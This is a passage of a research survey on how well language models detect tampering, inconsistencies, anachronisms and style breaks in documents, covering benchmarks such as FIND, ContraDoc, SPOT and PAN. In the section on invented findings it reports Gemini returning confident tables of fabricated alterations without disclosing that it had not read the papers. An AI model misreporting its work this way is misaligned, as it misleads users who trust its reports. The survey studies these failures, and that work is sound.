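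All seven proprietary models missed the inserted inconsistency in 78 of the 375 test documents. These documents had a median length of about 76,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the rest, and 45% of their inconsistencies were structural, compared with 25%. The relevant passages also tended to come later in the document. Pooling the seven models' answers would have caught the inconsistency in the other 297 documents (79%), 15 percentage points more than GPT-5 caught alone, but would also have produced many more flags to check. GPT-5.5 has since come close to 79% by itself.

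The averages may still overstate the models' ability, because the experts placed most of their inconsistencies in the first half of the document. Errors not planted for a test could also be much harder to find. Lovering and colleagues tested models on 45 financial reports in which analysts had come across existing errors, mostly in the sums of long tables. No model found more than 11% of these errors, and GPT-5 found 7%. They involved 19 passages on average, compared with five for the inconsistencies inserted in FIND, because a model has to read every number in a column to notice that the total is wrong.

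### Which side is wrong

One example in FIND uses a report on public finances in which a sentence gives the certified "free cash" for fiscal year 2023 as $32,813,163, while the table gives it as $38,813,163. The figures differ in one digit, and a model only has to quote both to meet the benchmark's requirements.

The excerpt doesn't show which figure for 2023 is right. The table lists $38,970,525 for 2022 and $24,949,530 for 2021, and either 2023 figure would be plausible beside those. A reader would have to find the certificate or ask whoever issued it. Lovering and colleagues left corrections out of the benchmark for this reason. They note that choosing between two conflicting passages may require a database value or knowledge of what the author intended, and that an editor could make a document consistent by changing the true figure to match the false one.

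The contradiction doesn't reveal its cause either. In this case an expert changed a digit on purpose, but a typo or a sentence left over from an earlier draft would look the same. The flag narrows an investigator's search to two places but doesn't establish whether anyone tampered with the document.

A longer document sometimes makes it easier to tell which figure was altered. If the sum of $38,813,163 also appeared in a summary and a chart, the lone $32,813,163 would look like the mistake. This assumes that whoever made the change altered only one mention, since changing every mention would leave no contradiction to find.

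### Real errors that nobody planted

GPT-5 returned about three flags per document in FIND, and at most one of them could match the inserted inconsistency. Counting every other flag as a false alarm would be unfair, because professional documents contain mistakes of their own. Scored that way, GPT-5's precision would be only about 20%.

Lovering and colleagues therefore had the financial experts grade GPT-5's other flags in 25 documents from each source. The experts judged 52.5% of them to be real inconsistencies that the documents' authors had missed, with the share ranging from 42.4% in company filings to 65.7% in bond disclosures. The overall share rose to 66.6% when it included flags that were useful but not strictly correct, such as those pointing out a confusing passage. GPT-5's precision was roughly 60%, counting as correct both the real inconsistencies and the inserted ones it found.

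Even experts found these judgments difficult. Working separately, they gave the same grade to only 58.8% of the flags, and they had to discuss the rest to settle on an answer. This makes the 52.5% less certain, though some of the errors are beyond dispute. In a set of 50 research papers on language processing, two of the researchers accepted 136 of 196 flags. In one of these papers, GPT-5 flagged a table that gave precision as 43.24, recall as 48.07 and F1 as 63.66. That is impossible, because F1 always lies between the other two.

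The researchers also tried the models on a draft of their own paper, in which they had deliberately understated the recall of the best models as "about 55%". Gemini 2.5 Pro caught this by comparing the sentence with the results table, but GPT-5 missed it. Between them, the two models found five other mistakes the researchers hadn't known about.

Kensho reports that GPT-5 found about one previously unknown inconsistency per financial document, which is excellent for proofreading but creates a problem for detecting tampering that better precision would not solve. Suppose the firm with 100 tampered documents among 100,000 holds only financial documents, and each change creates a contradiction. A model with GPT-5's recall would find 64 of those changes, along with around 100,000 honest mistakes. Even if it never raised a false alarm, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would point to tampering. The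 model would need some other reason to suspect a particular error, such as a motive for introducing it. A wrong bank account number is more suspicious than a wrong page reference because someone could profit from it.

Innocent contradictions are also common outside finance. In *PRISMM-Bench*, Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) report that peer reviewers flagged a mismatch between text, figures, tables or equations in 17.0% of papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference in 2025. The researchers turned 384 mismatches from two years of the conference into four-option multiple-choice questions. The best of the 21 models tested, which included GPT-5, averaged 53.9%.

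Their pilot experiments also show how a test of this kind can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the mismatch 57.6% of the time when it saw only the answer options. It could often guess the correct option from its length or phrasing. After the researchers converted the options into a uniform format, the figure fell to 34.0%, closer to the 25% expected by chance.

### False alarms in shorter texts

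*ContraDoc*, a 2024 test by Li, Raheja and Kumar, can measure how often a model wrongly flags an untouched document, because about half of its documents contain no planted contradiction. FIND has no untouched documents, so it can't measure this. To build *ContraDoc*, the researchers started with news articles, Wikipedia entries and stories. A language model chose a statement in each document and wrote a sentence that contradicted it. Software then inserted the new sentence or replaced the original with it. Human annotators removed the cases that did not work, leaving 449 contradictory documents.

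The contradictions range from plain negation ("Zully donated her kidney" against "Zully never donated her kidney") to conflicting emotions, such as a rescue team searching for a boy "worriedly" in one sentence and "happily" in another. Li and colleagues found that models had the most trouble with the subjective kinds and the least with negations and numbers. They did not find that longer documents were harder, but the longest had only about 2,200 tokens, so this doesn't conflict with the results from FIND.

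Two early models made opposite errors when asked whether a document contradicted itself. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when it answered yes, but it recognised only 8% of the contradictory documents. Llama 2, when it had to give evidence for its answer, said yes to 95% of the contradictory documents but also to almost all the documents without contradictions.

In January 2026, Tan, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o, by then an old model, in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. The model flagged 76.3% of the contradictory documents and 39.9% of the untouched ones. At those rates, if one document in 50 contained a contradiction, only 3.8% of the model's flags would be correct. The scoring counted every flag on an untouched document as wrong, but some of those flags may have pointed to real mistakes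 in the original articles, as in FIND.

In nearly a quarter of the contradictory documents, GPT-4o correctly reported a contradiction but pointed to something other than the planted sentence. It quoted the planted sentence in only 53.6% of them.

Tan and colleagues tried two ways of improving on this. In the first, they told the model to review its answer and revise it unless it was very confident. This cut GPT-4o's false positive rate from 39.9% to 14.4%, while recall fell only from 76.3% to 67.0%. If one document in 50 contained a contradiction, precision would more than double, to 8.7%. The same instruction hurt a weaker model, Llama 3.2 90B, reducing its recall from 61.6% to 26.7%.

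The paper's own method, redact-and-retry, is meant to help models locate contradictions. The model lists the sentences it finds contradictory, a program deletes them from the document, and the model searches what is left. These steps repeat until the model finds no more contradictions. With this method, GPT-4o's list included the planted sentence in 63.4% of cases, up from 53.6%, but averaged more than six sentences per document. A final step, in which the model discarded the weaker candidates, shortened the list to just over two sentences on average but lowered the success rate to 57.1%. The method cannot reduce false alarms about whole documents, because the yes-or-no verdict comes from the first search.

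Models have scored much worse on research papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. None of the ten models tested in May 2025 exceeded 21.1% recall or 6.1% precision. Such errors need not contradict anything else in the paper, so part of the task may require expert knowledge rather than the careful comparison that FIND requires.

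The two benchmarks also differ in how they treat flags that match no known error. Son and colleagues counted all such flags as false, which they considered safe because their case studies suggested that models very rarely found genuine errors beyond the known ones. Lovering and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about GPT-5, a later model, after checking its flags on research papers by hand. The SPOT precision figures may therefore be too low, at least for the stronger models. Counting these flags as false does not affect SPOT's recall, which was low, but the models tested are now well over a year old.

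### Invented findings

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) describe a model that reported tampered passages that weren't in the document, whereas a false alarm usually concerns something that is. They planted three changes in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversal such as "improvements" to "deteriorations", and an absurd substitution such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the changes in 60 of the papers.

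| Test | Papers | Changes found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 18.8–81.2% |
| Small batches | 10 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42.3–75.4% |
| Large batches | 48 | 4 of 144 | 2.8% | 1.1–6.9% |

The first two results come from too few papers for the difference between them to be meaningful, but the drop in the third is far too large to be chance. Gemini returned complete tables of findings, with page numbers and supposed original wording, without saying that it had been unable to read the papers. The prompt had suggested that the papers contained silly insertions, and Gemini invented some, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". None of these phrases appeared in any of the papers.

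Parekh and colleagues present this as an effect of batch size, but acknowledge a serious confound. In every test they gave Gemini web addresses and asked it to fetch the papers, so it may have failed to retrieve them and answered anyway. The batch sizes make this explanation more likely. The "large" test consisted of six batches of eight papers, but one of the "small" batches had seven, and Gemini found 15 of the 21 changes in that batch. One more paper is unlikely to have caused such a large drop. The researchers propose keeping the batch size fixed and comparing fetched papers with papers pasted into the prompt.

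The study grew out of university coursework. It also used only the free version of one model and ran each test once, so it cannot give a reliable rate for invented findings. It does show that invented findings can look the same as a genuine report, so a user who received only the table would have no reason to doubt it.

A program can easily catch this kind of invention. If a model claims that a paper contains "telepathic squirrel", the program can search the paper for those words and reject the finding if they are missing. FIND's score for quoted evidence similarly gives no credit for a quotation that does not occur in the document. This kind of check will not catch a model that quotes a real passage and wrongly calls it contradictory.

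In the tests where Gemini seems to have read the papers, it found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 reversals and 6 of 12 misspellings. The samples are small, and "dolphin choir" accounted for most of the absurd insertions. Still, one would expect reversals to be harder to find than absurd insertions, because a reversed claim is grammatical and on topic, and a reader can only catch it by comparing it with the rest of the argument.

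### When the user asks about something else

Unlike all of these tests, *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2025) did not tell the model to look for errors. Kurfalı and Östling inserted three statements into Wikipedia text of about 5,000 words, each naming a different capital (Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith) for an invented country, Xaltruvia. They then asked, "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?" No city is the correct answer, so a careful reader would mention the disagreement.

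Across ten models, 82.6% of responses gave a single name, 14.2% mentioned more than one, and in 3.1% the model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. The share of single-name responses ranged from 64.6% for Qwen2.5-32B to 98.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Most of the ten models were small. In a preliminary trial with 50 documents, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected the conflict and usually refused to choose, which is partly why the researchers left them out of the main experiment.

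Repetition strongly influenced which name a model chose. In the baseline arrangement, stating a name five times instead of once multiplied the odds of Llama 3.1 8B favouring that name by 63, but the odds for the larger Llama 3.3 70B by only 2.3. The order of the statements also mattered, but its effect differed between models. Someone who tampers with a document could exploit this by repeating a false claim. The reader would receive a confident answer and no hint that another passage contradicts it.

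The same researchers later got a worse result with a newer model. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) inserted two conflicting names for the same person, such as the original singer of an invented band, into collections of news articles and asked models who the person was. GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of 2,400 queries when the text was about 1,000 words long, and in 13 when it was 25,000 words long. All 12 models tested gave both names in less than 1% of queries at either length.

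These results don't show that GPT-5.2 is less observant than GPT-4o, because the tests differed. The new prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name", which discourages any remark about a conflict. When the researchers removed that sentence in a smaller experiment, models mentioned the conflict more often but still didn't mention it in a large majority of cases. The researchers also ran the reasoning models at the lowest setting, and they warn that the results may not hold for models that reason at length. The conflicting names were also in separate articles, as they would be in search results, where a reader might expect sources to disagree.

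*Conflict Blindness* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2026) uses its title term for cases where a model answers from one part of its material and silently ignores another part that conflicts with it. Such an answer is harder to catch than an ordinary fabrication, because a user who checks it against the document will find a passage that supports it.

A model that doesn't mention a contradiction may never have registered it, or may have registered it and lost track of it before answering. It may also retain the conflict but base its answer on something else, such as how often each claim appears. No one has yet established which of these explanations is right, but if models do retain the conflict, training them to mention it might be enough. In FIND, models found most planted contradictions when asked to look for them, but GPT-5 wrote about 11,000 tokens per document to do so, whereas GPT-5.2 was answering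 a simple question with almost no reasoning.

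## Anachronisms and clashes with what the model already knows

A reader can sometimes spot a false sentence even if it contradicts nothing else in the document, because it conflicts with what the reader knows about the world. The simplest case is an anachronism, a mention of something that did not yet exist at the document's date.

Suppose a lease dated March 2015 has a clause excusing late rent during COVID-19 restrictions. The World Health Organization named the disease in February 2020, so nobody could have written the clause in March 2015. A reader can detect the problem by comparing the date in the lease's heading with the date of the disease's name. Lorenzo Valla reasoned the same way about the mention of Constantinople in Constantine's supposed decree.

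Each step can be wrong. The date at the top may be false, in which case the whole lease is more recent and the clause may be original. The parties may also have openly amended the lease in 2020 and left the old date in place. An anachronism therefore suggests an insertion only if the rest of the document fits the stated date.

Dating the thing mentioned is often harder. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) lists the invention of photography under 1826 but elsewhere dates practical photography to 1839. John Quincy Adams was president from 1825 to 1829, so a photograph of him in office is barely conceivable if photography dates from 1826 and impossible if it dates from 1839.

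Finally, a reader may know both dates but fail to compare them. Many changes, such as a longer payment deadline, also introduce nothing that the reader could date.

### Facts, words and attitudes

The lease contains an anachronism of fact because it refers to an event that had not yet happened. An anachronism of word uses a name that did not yet exist for something that did. A hospital note from 1980 could describe a patient with AIDS, because the disease was already spreading, but not by that name, which US health officials adopted in 1982.

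Anachronisms of attitude are the hardest to identify. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) collects 250 passages from books of 1905–1914 on topics that people now understand differently. Some passages differ from modern accounts in their facts. For example, Alsace was then part of Germany, and doctors often blamed beri-beri on a fungus rather than poor diet. Others differ in what the writer could imagine. A 1913 description of sunrise on the moon is full of colour because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. A forger could introduce an anachronism by adding a bleak, colourless sunrise to that book, without using any word or object from after 1913.

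Even experts struggle with such judgments. When three of them assessed whether model-written passages were plausible for 1914, they agreed 79.4% of the time, only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. They often had to look things up and had no clear standard for judging attitudes. Experts can also be too suspicious. In *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), two humanities scholars each mistook about 40% of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine writing.

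### Telephones, photographs and presidents

No study has planted anachronisms in otherwise genuine documents and measured whether language models find them. The closest tests on text use isolated statements. In an older task, described in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models judge whether a single sentence is anachronistic. In one example, a man speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima.

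Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman ran a more systematic version on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025 that doesn't reason at length before answering. They gave it batches of statements that each paired a US president with an activity, such as travelling by railway while in office, and told it to label each one "Possible" or "Not possible". If a president left office in year *b* and the activity first became possible in year *t*, the correct label is "Possible" whenever

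*t* ≤ *b*.

To avoid disputes, they dropped presidents who served between a technology's invention and its first recorded use in the White House.

When batches had equal numbers of possible and impossible statements, GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 99.8% of statements in batches of six, 93.2% in batches of ten and 99.2% in batches of twenty. The dip at ten may not be real, because every figure printed for that batch size is identical to one from a different experiment in the same paper, probably because the wrong rows were copied.

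GPT-4.1 made few errors. Some came from being too strict about the early adoption of a technology, which would lead a detector to flag genuine passages. It denied that Zachary Taylor or Millard Fillmore could have appeared in a photograph while president, though photography was practical by the 1840s. The error about Taylor is surprising because a worked example in the prompt said that James K. Polk, his immediate predecessor, could have appeared in one. GPT-4.1 was also sometimes too lenient near a boundary, which would lead a detector to miss inserted passages. It accepted a photograph of John Quincy Adams in office, and it accepted that George W. Bush and Barack Obama had used generative AI as president.

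One of the listed errors looks like a mistake in the answer key. GPT-4.1 rejected the statement that Ulysses S. Grant used the White House telephone. According to the paper, Grant left office in 1877 and the White House had no telephone until 1879, so the model was right.

The researchers then tried asking whether a historical figure could have exchanged letters with a president, but this mixed up what was possible with what was likely. GPT-4.1 first answered that Rutherford B. Hayes and Dwight D. Eisenhower couldn't have met, then noticed that their lives had overlapped from 1890 to 1893. So the researchers switched to a purely chronological question, whether a group of presidents had all been alive at the same time. The answer is yes if

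latest birth year ≤ earliest death year.

The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on batches of six groups.

| Presidents in each group | Half the groups overlap | All overlap | None overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 79.7% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 85.4% | 62.4% | 95.5% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy fell as the groups grew, almost entirely because it answered that there was no overlap when there was one. It still recognised impossible groups well. In a search for anachronisms, this pattern would produce false alarms, especially in passages that mention several people or events.

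Newer models would probably do better on the anachronism tests, which the researchers ran only on GPT-4.1. On another task in the same study, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort or above put lists of up to 43 presidents in order without a mistake, whereas GPT-4.1 never got a list of 30 or more entirely right. But the anachronism tests alerted the model and told it exactly which activity to check. In a real document, it would first have to find the one suspicious mention among hundreds.

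### Noticing the object but not the problem

In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted modern objects, such as golf carts and helicopters, into 1,600 photographs taken between 1870 and 1929. They asked models whether the object was in the picture and, separately, whether the whole scene fit its stated country and period.

Models often recognised the object and still accepted the scene. When GPT-4o correctly identified the object in an altered photograph, it still called the scene consistent with the period 26.2% of the time, compared with 19.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.2 11B was among the best at recognising the objects but accepted 77.2% of the scenes. The rejection rate also varied by object. Averaged over 18 models, traffic cones were nearly as easy to recognise as helicopters, but models rejected only 20.1% of scenes with a recognised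 cone, compared with 59.9% with a recognised helicopter.

The four commercial models accepted between 84.3% and 99.6% of the scenes in which they had recognised an inserted object that suited the period, so they were not simply reacting to signs of editing.

GPT-4o judged both the original and the altered version correctly in only 10.7% of 84 especially difficult pairs of photographs. When Park and colleagues added a note with the relevant object's name and the date it was invented or became common, the score rose to 92.9%. The note may have supplied a date that GPT-4o lacked, or it may just have directed its attention to the right object. If the second explanation also holds for text, a model might find more anachronisms by first listing everything datable in a document and then checking each item, though nobody has tested this.

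### Present-day language in period text

Models also produce anachronisms. Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue them in the same style. A separate model, trained to estimate publication dates, placed most of the continuations much too late, with a peak in the twenty-first century. One continuation of a 1913 passage about photography includes the phrase "wildlife and candid human photography", though the expression "candid camera" only came into use around 1930.

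Giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose instead of one did not help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, matched the period far better, though its prose was less coherent. The dating model misclassified continuations from a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on period passages as genuine period prose. Experts did better, picking the genuine passage from a set of four 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's version 30% of the time.

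This experiment tests only writing, and a model that writes anachronistic prose may still recognise it when reading. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up covering 1831–1930, provides some evidence for this. The researchers showed reasoning models their own poor answers, each next to a genuine period text. The models chose the genuine text 71% to 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing. However, someone reading a tampered document has no genuine version of the passage to compare it with.

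The follow-up also found that models have become much better at imitating period style. On a scale where 100 means that a model's passages match their target dates as well as authentic ones do, GPT-4o scored 19.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3. Models did less well at writing what a particular kind of person would have said. The best score was 71.7, on a scale that sets the average for genuine passages at 90. The models overused "thee" and "thou", for instance, and made female characters exaggeratedly pious. Someone who uses a current model to add a passage to an old text can therefore avoid most of the wrong vocabulary, but the passage may still contain anachronisms of attitude, which experts find hard to judge.

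A model trained only on old text might make a good detector, because it has never read about anything later. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) trained a model on text up to 1913 and found that it assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of later events than to descriptions of earlier ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed little change across the same dates. Nobody has tried such a model on planted passages, and it would be useful only for documents from before its cutoff.

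### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A language model learns many facts in training, and a passage that contradicts one of them might have been tampered with. An anachronism is one such contradiction, but a false birthplace or a wrong chemical formula could also arouse suspicion.

By default, though, models tend to believe the document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, many of them about films and other creative works, and put a sentence with a false answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. They did so almost as often for well-known subjects as for obscure ones.

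Models resisted the false answer more often when they had already answered the question in an earlier turn. In that setup, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the best-known ones. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer only 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, though DeepSeek V3 still gave it 70.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Claude evidently had knowledge they could use to reject the false answers, but they rarely used it unless told to.

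Some of the false sentences happened to be anachronisms. One named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Llama 4 Maverick still gave its own answer. The scoring recorded only which answer a model gave, so it doesn't show how often models remarked on a conflict.

Plausible falsehoods, the kind a careful forger would write, mislead models more than absurd ones do. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer from their own knowledge and showed them a passage that either agreed or disagreed with it. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed. Its accuracy fell to 71.8% when the passage was an implausible contradiction, such as the claim that a dance party had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. It fell to 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible, such as the claim that Mars's gravity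 had caused the grooves.

That result is much worse than GPT-5.5's, but the two tests are hard to compare. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model that followed them disobeyed its instructions but didn't necessarily say anything false. Jeripity Venkata's questions had simpler answers, and his prompt warned of errors.

### Why a clash may be a false alarm

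When a passage contradicts what a model remembers, the memory may be wrong, and a true sentence will then look like an error. Models often misremember obscure facts. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62.0% of Jeripity Venkata's questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 52.0%.

Genuine corrections cause the same problem, because a document that overturns an accepted view contradicts most earlier writing on the subject. A model trained only on books up to 1914 could reasonably flag a correct explanation of beri-beri.

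The most predictable false alarms concern events after a model's training data ends, a point called the training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates these cutoffs, gives the example of the boxer George Foreman, who died on 21 March 2025. A model with an earlier cutoff may answer that he is still alive, so a genuine obituary would contradict its training data. Models vary in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their estimated cutoffs. Gemma 3 4B declined 13% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99% of the time.

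Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how badly this affects detection. They showed models real news from after the models' cutoffs and invented news articles, one passage at a time with the current date, and asked whether each passage was fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
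| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% |

The models had excellent recall, but they also flagged nearly half of the real news. If one passage in 50 were fabricated, only about 4% of their flags would be correct.

The models could still tell the two kinds apart to some extent. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time. They may have relied on something other than the events described, since a language model wrote all the fabricated articles. Either way, a model that can pick the most suspicious of five passages may be unable to decide whether a single passage is suspicious enough to flag.

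The same models questioned fabricated information far less often when they were given another task. Zhang and Stadie asked three of them to forecast share prices using sources that included a fabricated article. In forecasts based on a single search, the model cited the invented event as a reason for its prediction 95% of the time and questioned whether the event had happened only 6% of the time.

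## Breaks in writing style

An inserted sentence can be true and agree with everything around it but still sound as if someone else wrote it. Textual critics test for this by comparing a suspect line with the author's other works. A language model often has only the document itself, so it has to look for places where the writing style changes. Researchers call this style change detection and have held competitions in it since 2016.

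### Comparing neighbouring sentences

A program for this task usually describes each sentence with a list of numbers, measures how much each list differs from the next, and marks a boundary wherever the difference is large. Suppose a lease contains these four sentences, and the program counts contractions, forms of "you" and uses of "shall".

| | Sentence | Contractions | "You" | "Shall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
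| 1 | The tenant shall pay the rent on the first day of each month. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | The landlord shall keep the roof and the drains in good repair. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | You'll get your deposit back if you don't wreck anything. | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | The tenant shall give two months' notice before leaving. | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The differences add up to 0 between sentences 1 and 2, then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 between sentences 2 and 3, and 6 between sentences 3 and 4. If the program marks every total above 3, it outputs 0, 1, 1, where 1 means a change.

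The output doesn't show which sentence was added. A reader would suspect sentence 3, the informal one, because the formal style resumes after it. If the informal sentence had come last, there would be only one change in style, and the text on either side of it could be the addition.

Three counts are enough here only because the example is crude. Boriceanu and Băltoiu (2025), in *Style Change Detection Using Graph and Structural Linguistic Features*, combined many hand-built measures of vocabulary and grammar with graphs of which words follow which. Most recent systems instead use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the sentence. To make embeddings reflect style, Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, further trained a version of the model Mistral 7B to give similar embeddings to texts by the same author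 and different ones to texts by different authors.

A small neural network then takes the embeddings *a* and *b* of two neighbouring sentences and calculates

*p* = σ(*W*₂ · ReLU(*W*₁ · [*a*, *b*, |*a* − *b*|])).

Here |*a* − *b*| lists the size of the difference at each position, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are weights the network learns from labelled examples. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ turns the result into *p*, a score between 0 and 1. The system marks a change if *p* is above a threshold. A user could see from the table which habit revealed the second writer, but can't see this from the embeddings because each contains 1,536 numbers.

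### The PAN shared task

PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, runs the main competition. For the 2025 competition, Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues built documents by mixing sentences from different users' Reddit posts (*Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025*, 2025). Entrants' programs had to decide whether the author changed between each pair of neighbouring sentences.

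The documents came in three levels of difficulty, with 6,000 at each level. Easy documents cover several topics, so a change of subject often gives away a change of author. Medium documents stay closer to one subject. Hard documents have a single subject and sentences that are similar in style. In one medium document that Sung and colleagues reprint, two people are arguing about the World Cup. Their subject is the same, but their style differs because one writes "football" and the other "soccer".

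PAN scores entries by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the places where the author changes and one for the places where the author stays the same. This stops a program from doing well by ignoring the rarer kind. If the author stays the same in a share *s* of all pairs, a program that never marks a change gets

*s* / (1 + *s*).

Zangerle and colleagues report that such a program scored 0.439, 0.440 and 0.453 at the three levels. These scores imply that the author changes at roughly one gap in five, far more often than in a contract with one inserted clause.

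In *Better Call Claude*, Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025) tested four general-purpose models on the documents without giving the models training examples. They told each model to ignore the topic and consider features such as punctuation, rare words, sarcasm and misspellings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was easily the best in a trial on 250 documents, so they then ran it on the full validation sets, which PAN sets aside for tuning.

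| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained system at each level | 0.959 | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.856 | 0.818 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (250 documents) | 0.682 | 0.661 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (250 documents) | 0.633 | 0.608 | 0.526 |
| GPT-4o (250 documents) | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.511 |
| Never marking a change | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.453 |

Claude almost matched the best trained system at the medium level but fell far behind at the hard level, where topic didn't help. GPT-4o barely beat the score of about 0.49 that a program got by marking three changes at random. All four models are now old, and their successors may do better.

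The comparison with the trained systems is only approximate, because their scores come from PAN's separate test set. (*Team "better_call_claude"*, a second paper from largely the same team (Schmidt, Römisch and colleagues, 2025), gives identical figures for Claude but describes them as test results.) Claude's prompt also included a hint to assume about three authors, because the researchers had found that most documents in the data had two to four. Someone checking a suspect contract wouldn't know what number to suggest.

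Römisch and colleagues found that the more changes Claude marked in a document, the more mistakes it made, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.46. The number of real changes mattered much less. They conclude that Claude tends to mark too many changes. The advice to expect three authors may have contributed, since a model that follows it will look for at least two changes even if the document has only one. Marking too many changes would produce false alarms in a search for tampering.

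### Forum replies and fan fiction

The trained systems' high scores on Reddit posts may be due in good part to how people write on Reddit. Schmidt and colleagues found that more than 10% of the sentences in the data were exact duplicates, many of them from standard notices by moderators and bots. For example, "In general, be courteous to others" occurs 3,296 times. A program can learn that the author changes when such a notice ends, and so find the boundary without learning anything about style.

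Their own trained system reads all of a document's sentences in order before deciding where the changes are. They acknowledge that its strength comes more from the order and distribution of the sentences than from style, and they suggest shuffling the sentences in future tests. In 2022, one entrant avoided the problem of style by looking for information online, which a textual critic would call external evidence, and got a nearly perfect result.

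Sung and colleagues suspect another shortcut. Replies on Reddit often begin with "Exactly", "Yeah" or "Ah". These words suggest a new speaker even when the two people write alike, and a system trained on thousands of threads could learn to rely on them.

In 2026 PAN switched to fan fiction, stories by amateur writers that reuse existing characters and settings. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues explain in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) that this let them use longer excerpts on a single topic. The narrators of these stories aren't replying to each other. Sung and colleagues ran their own system and reconstructions of two leading 2025 entries on both years' data. Both entries use DeBERTa, a smaller language model that reads text in both directions.

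| System | 2025 easy | 2025 medium | 2025 hard | 2026 easy | 2026 medium | 2026 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa with a classifier | 0.958 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.735 |
| DeBERTa with contrastive training | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.827 | 0.980 | 0.550 | 0.489 |
| Mistral, using several sentences on each side | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.772 | 0.992 | 0.707 | 0.743 |
| DeBERTa and Mistral combined | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.844 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

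In 2026, every system did almost perfectly at the easy level but got worse at the other two, even though the new training set has about ten times as many sentences. The Mistral system held up better than either DeBERTa system. One reason may be that its training material included fan fiction.

The 2026 figures are validation scores, not PAN's official results. Sung and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same documents they used for scoring, so the true performance is probably a little worse. The organisers were due to present the official results in Jena on 24 September, according to the programme in PAN's *Shared Tasks* (2026).

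The drop is what one would expect if the earlier systems had relied on transition words, but the two datasets differ in other ways. Changes of author seem to be much rarer at the 2026 medium level. The baseline there scored 0.489, the score a program that never marked a change would get if about 96% of neighbouring sentences shared an author. Rare changes lower precision, as they do with tampered documents. If the 96% estimate is right, even the combined system's F1 on the changes alone would be a little under 0.5. Deleting the opening words from the Reddit replies and running the 2025 systems again would test more directly whether those systems relied on transition words.

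Sung and colleagues instead tried other kinds of writing, mixing passages by two to four authors within each of five genres. On science and technology forums, which are conversational like Reddit, DeBERTa scored 0.913 and the basic Mistral system 0.744. On instructions, the hardest genre for both, DeBERTa fell to 0.609 and Mistral only to 0.686. This fits the idea that DeBERTa benefits from conversational cues, although technical slang could also explain its success on the forums. The low scores on instructions are discouraging for checking contracts or manuals, which use similarly standardised language.

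### Edits to a model's own story

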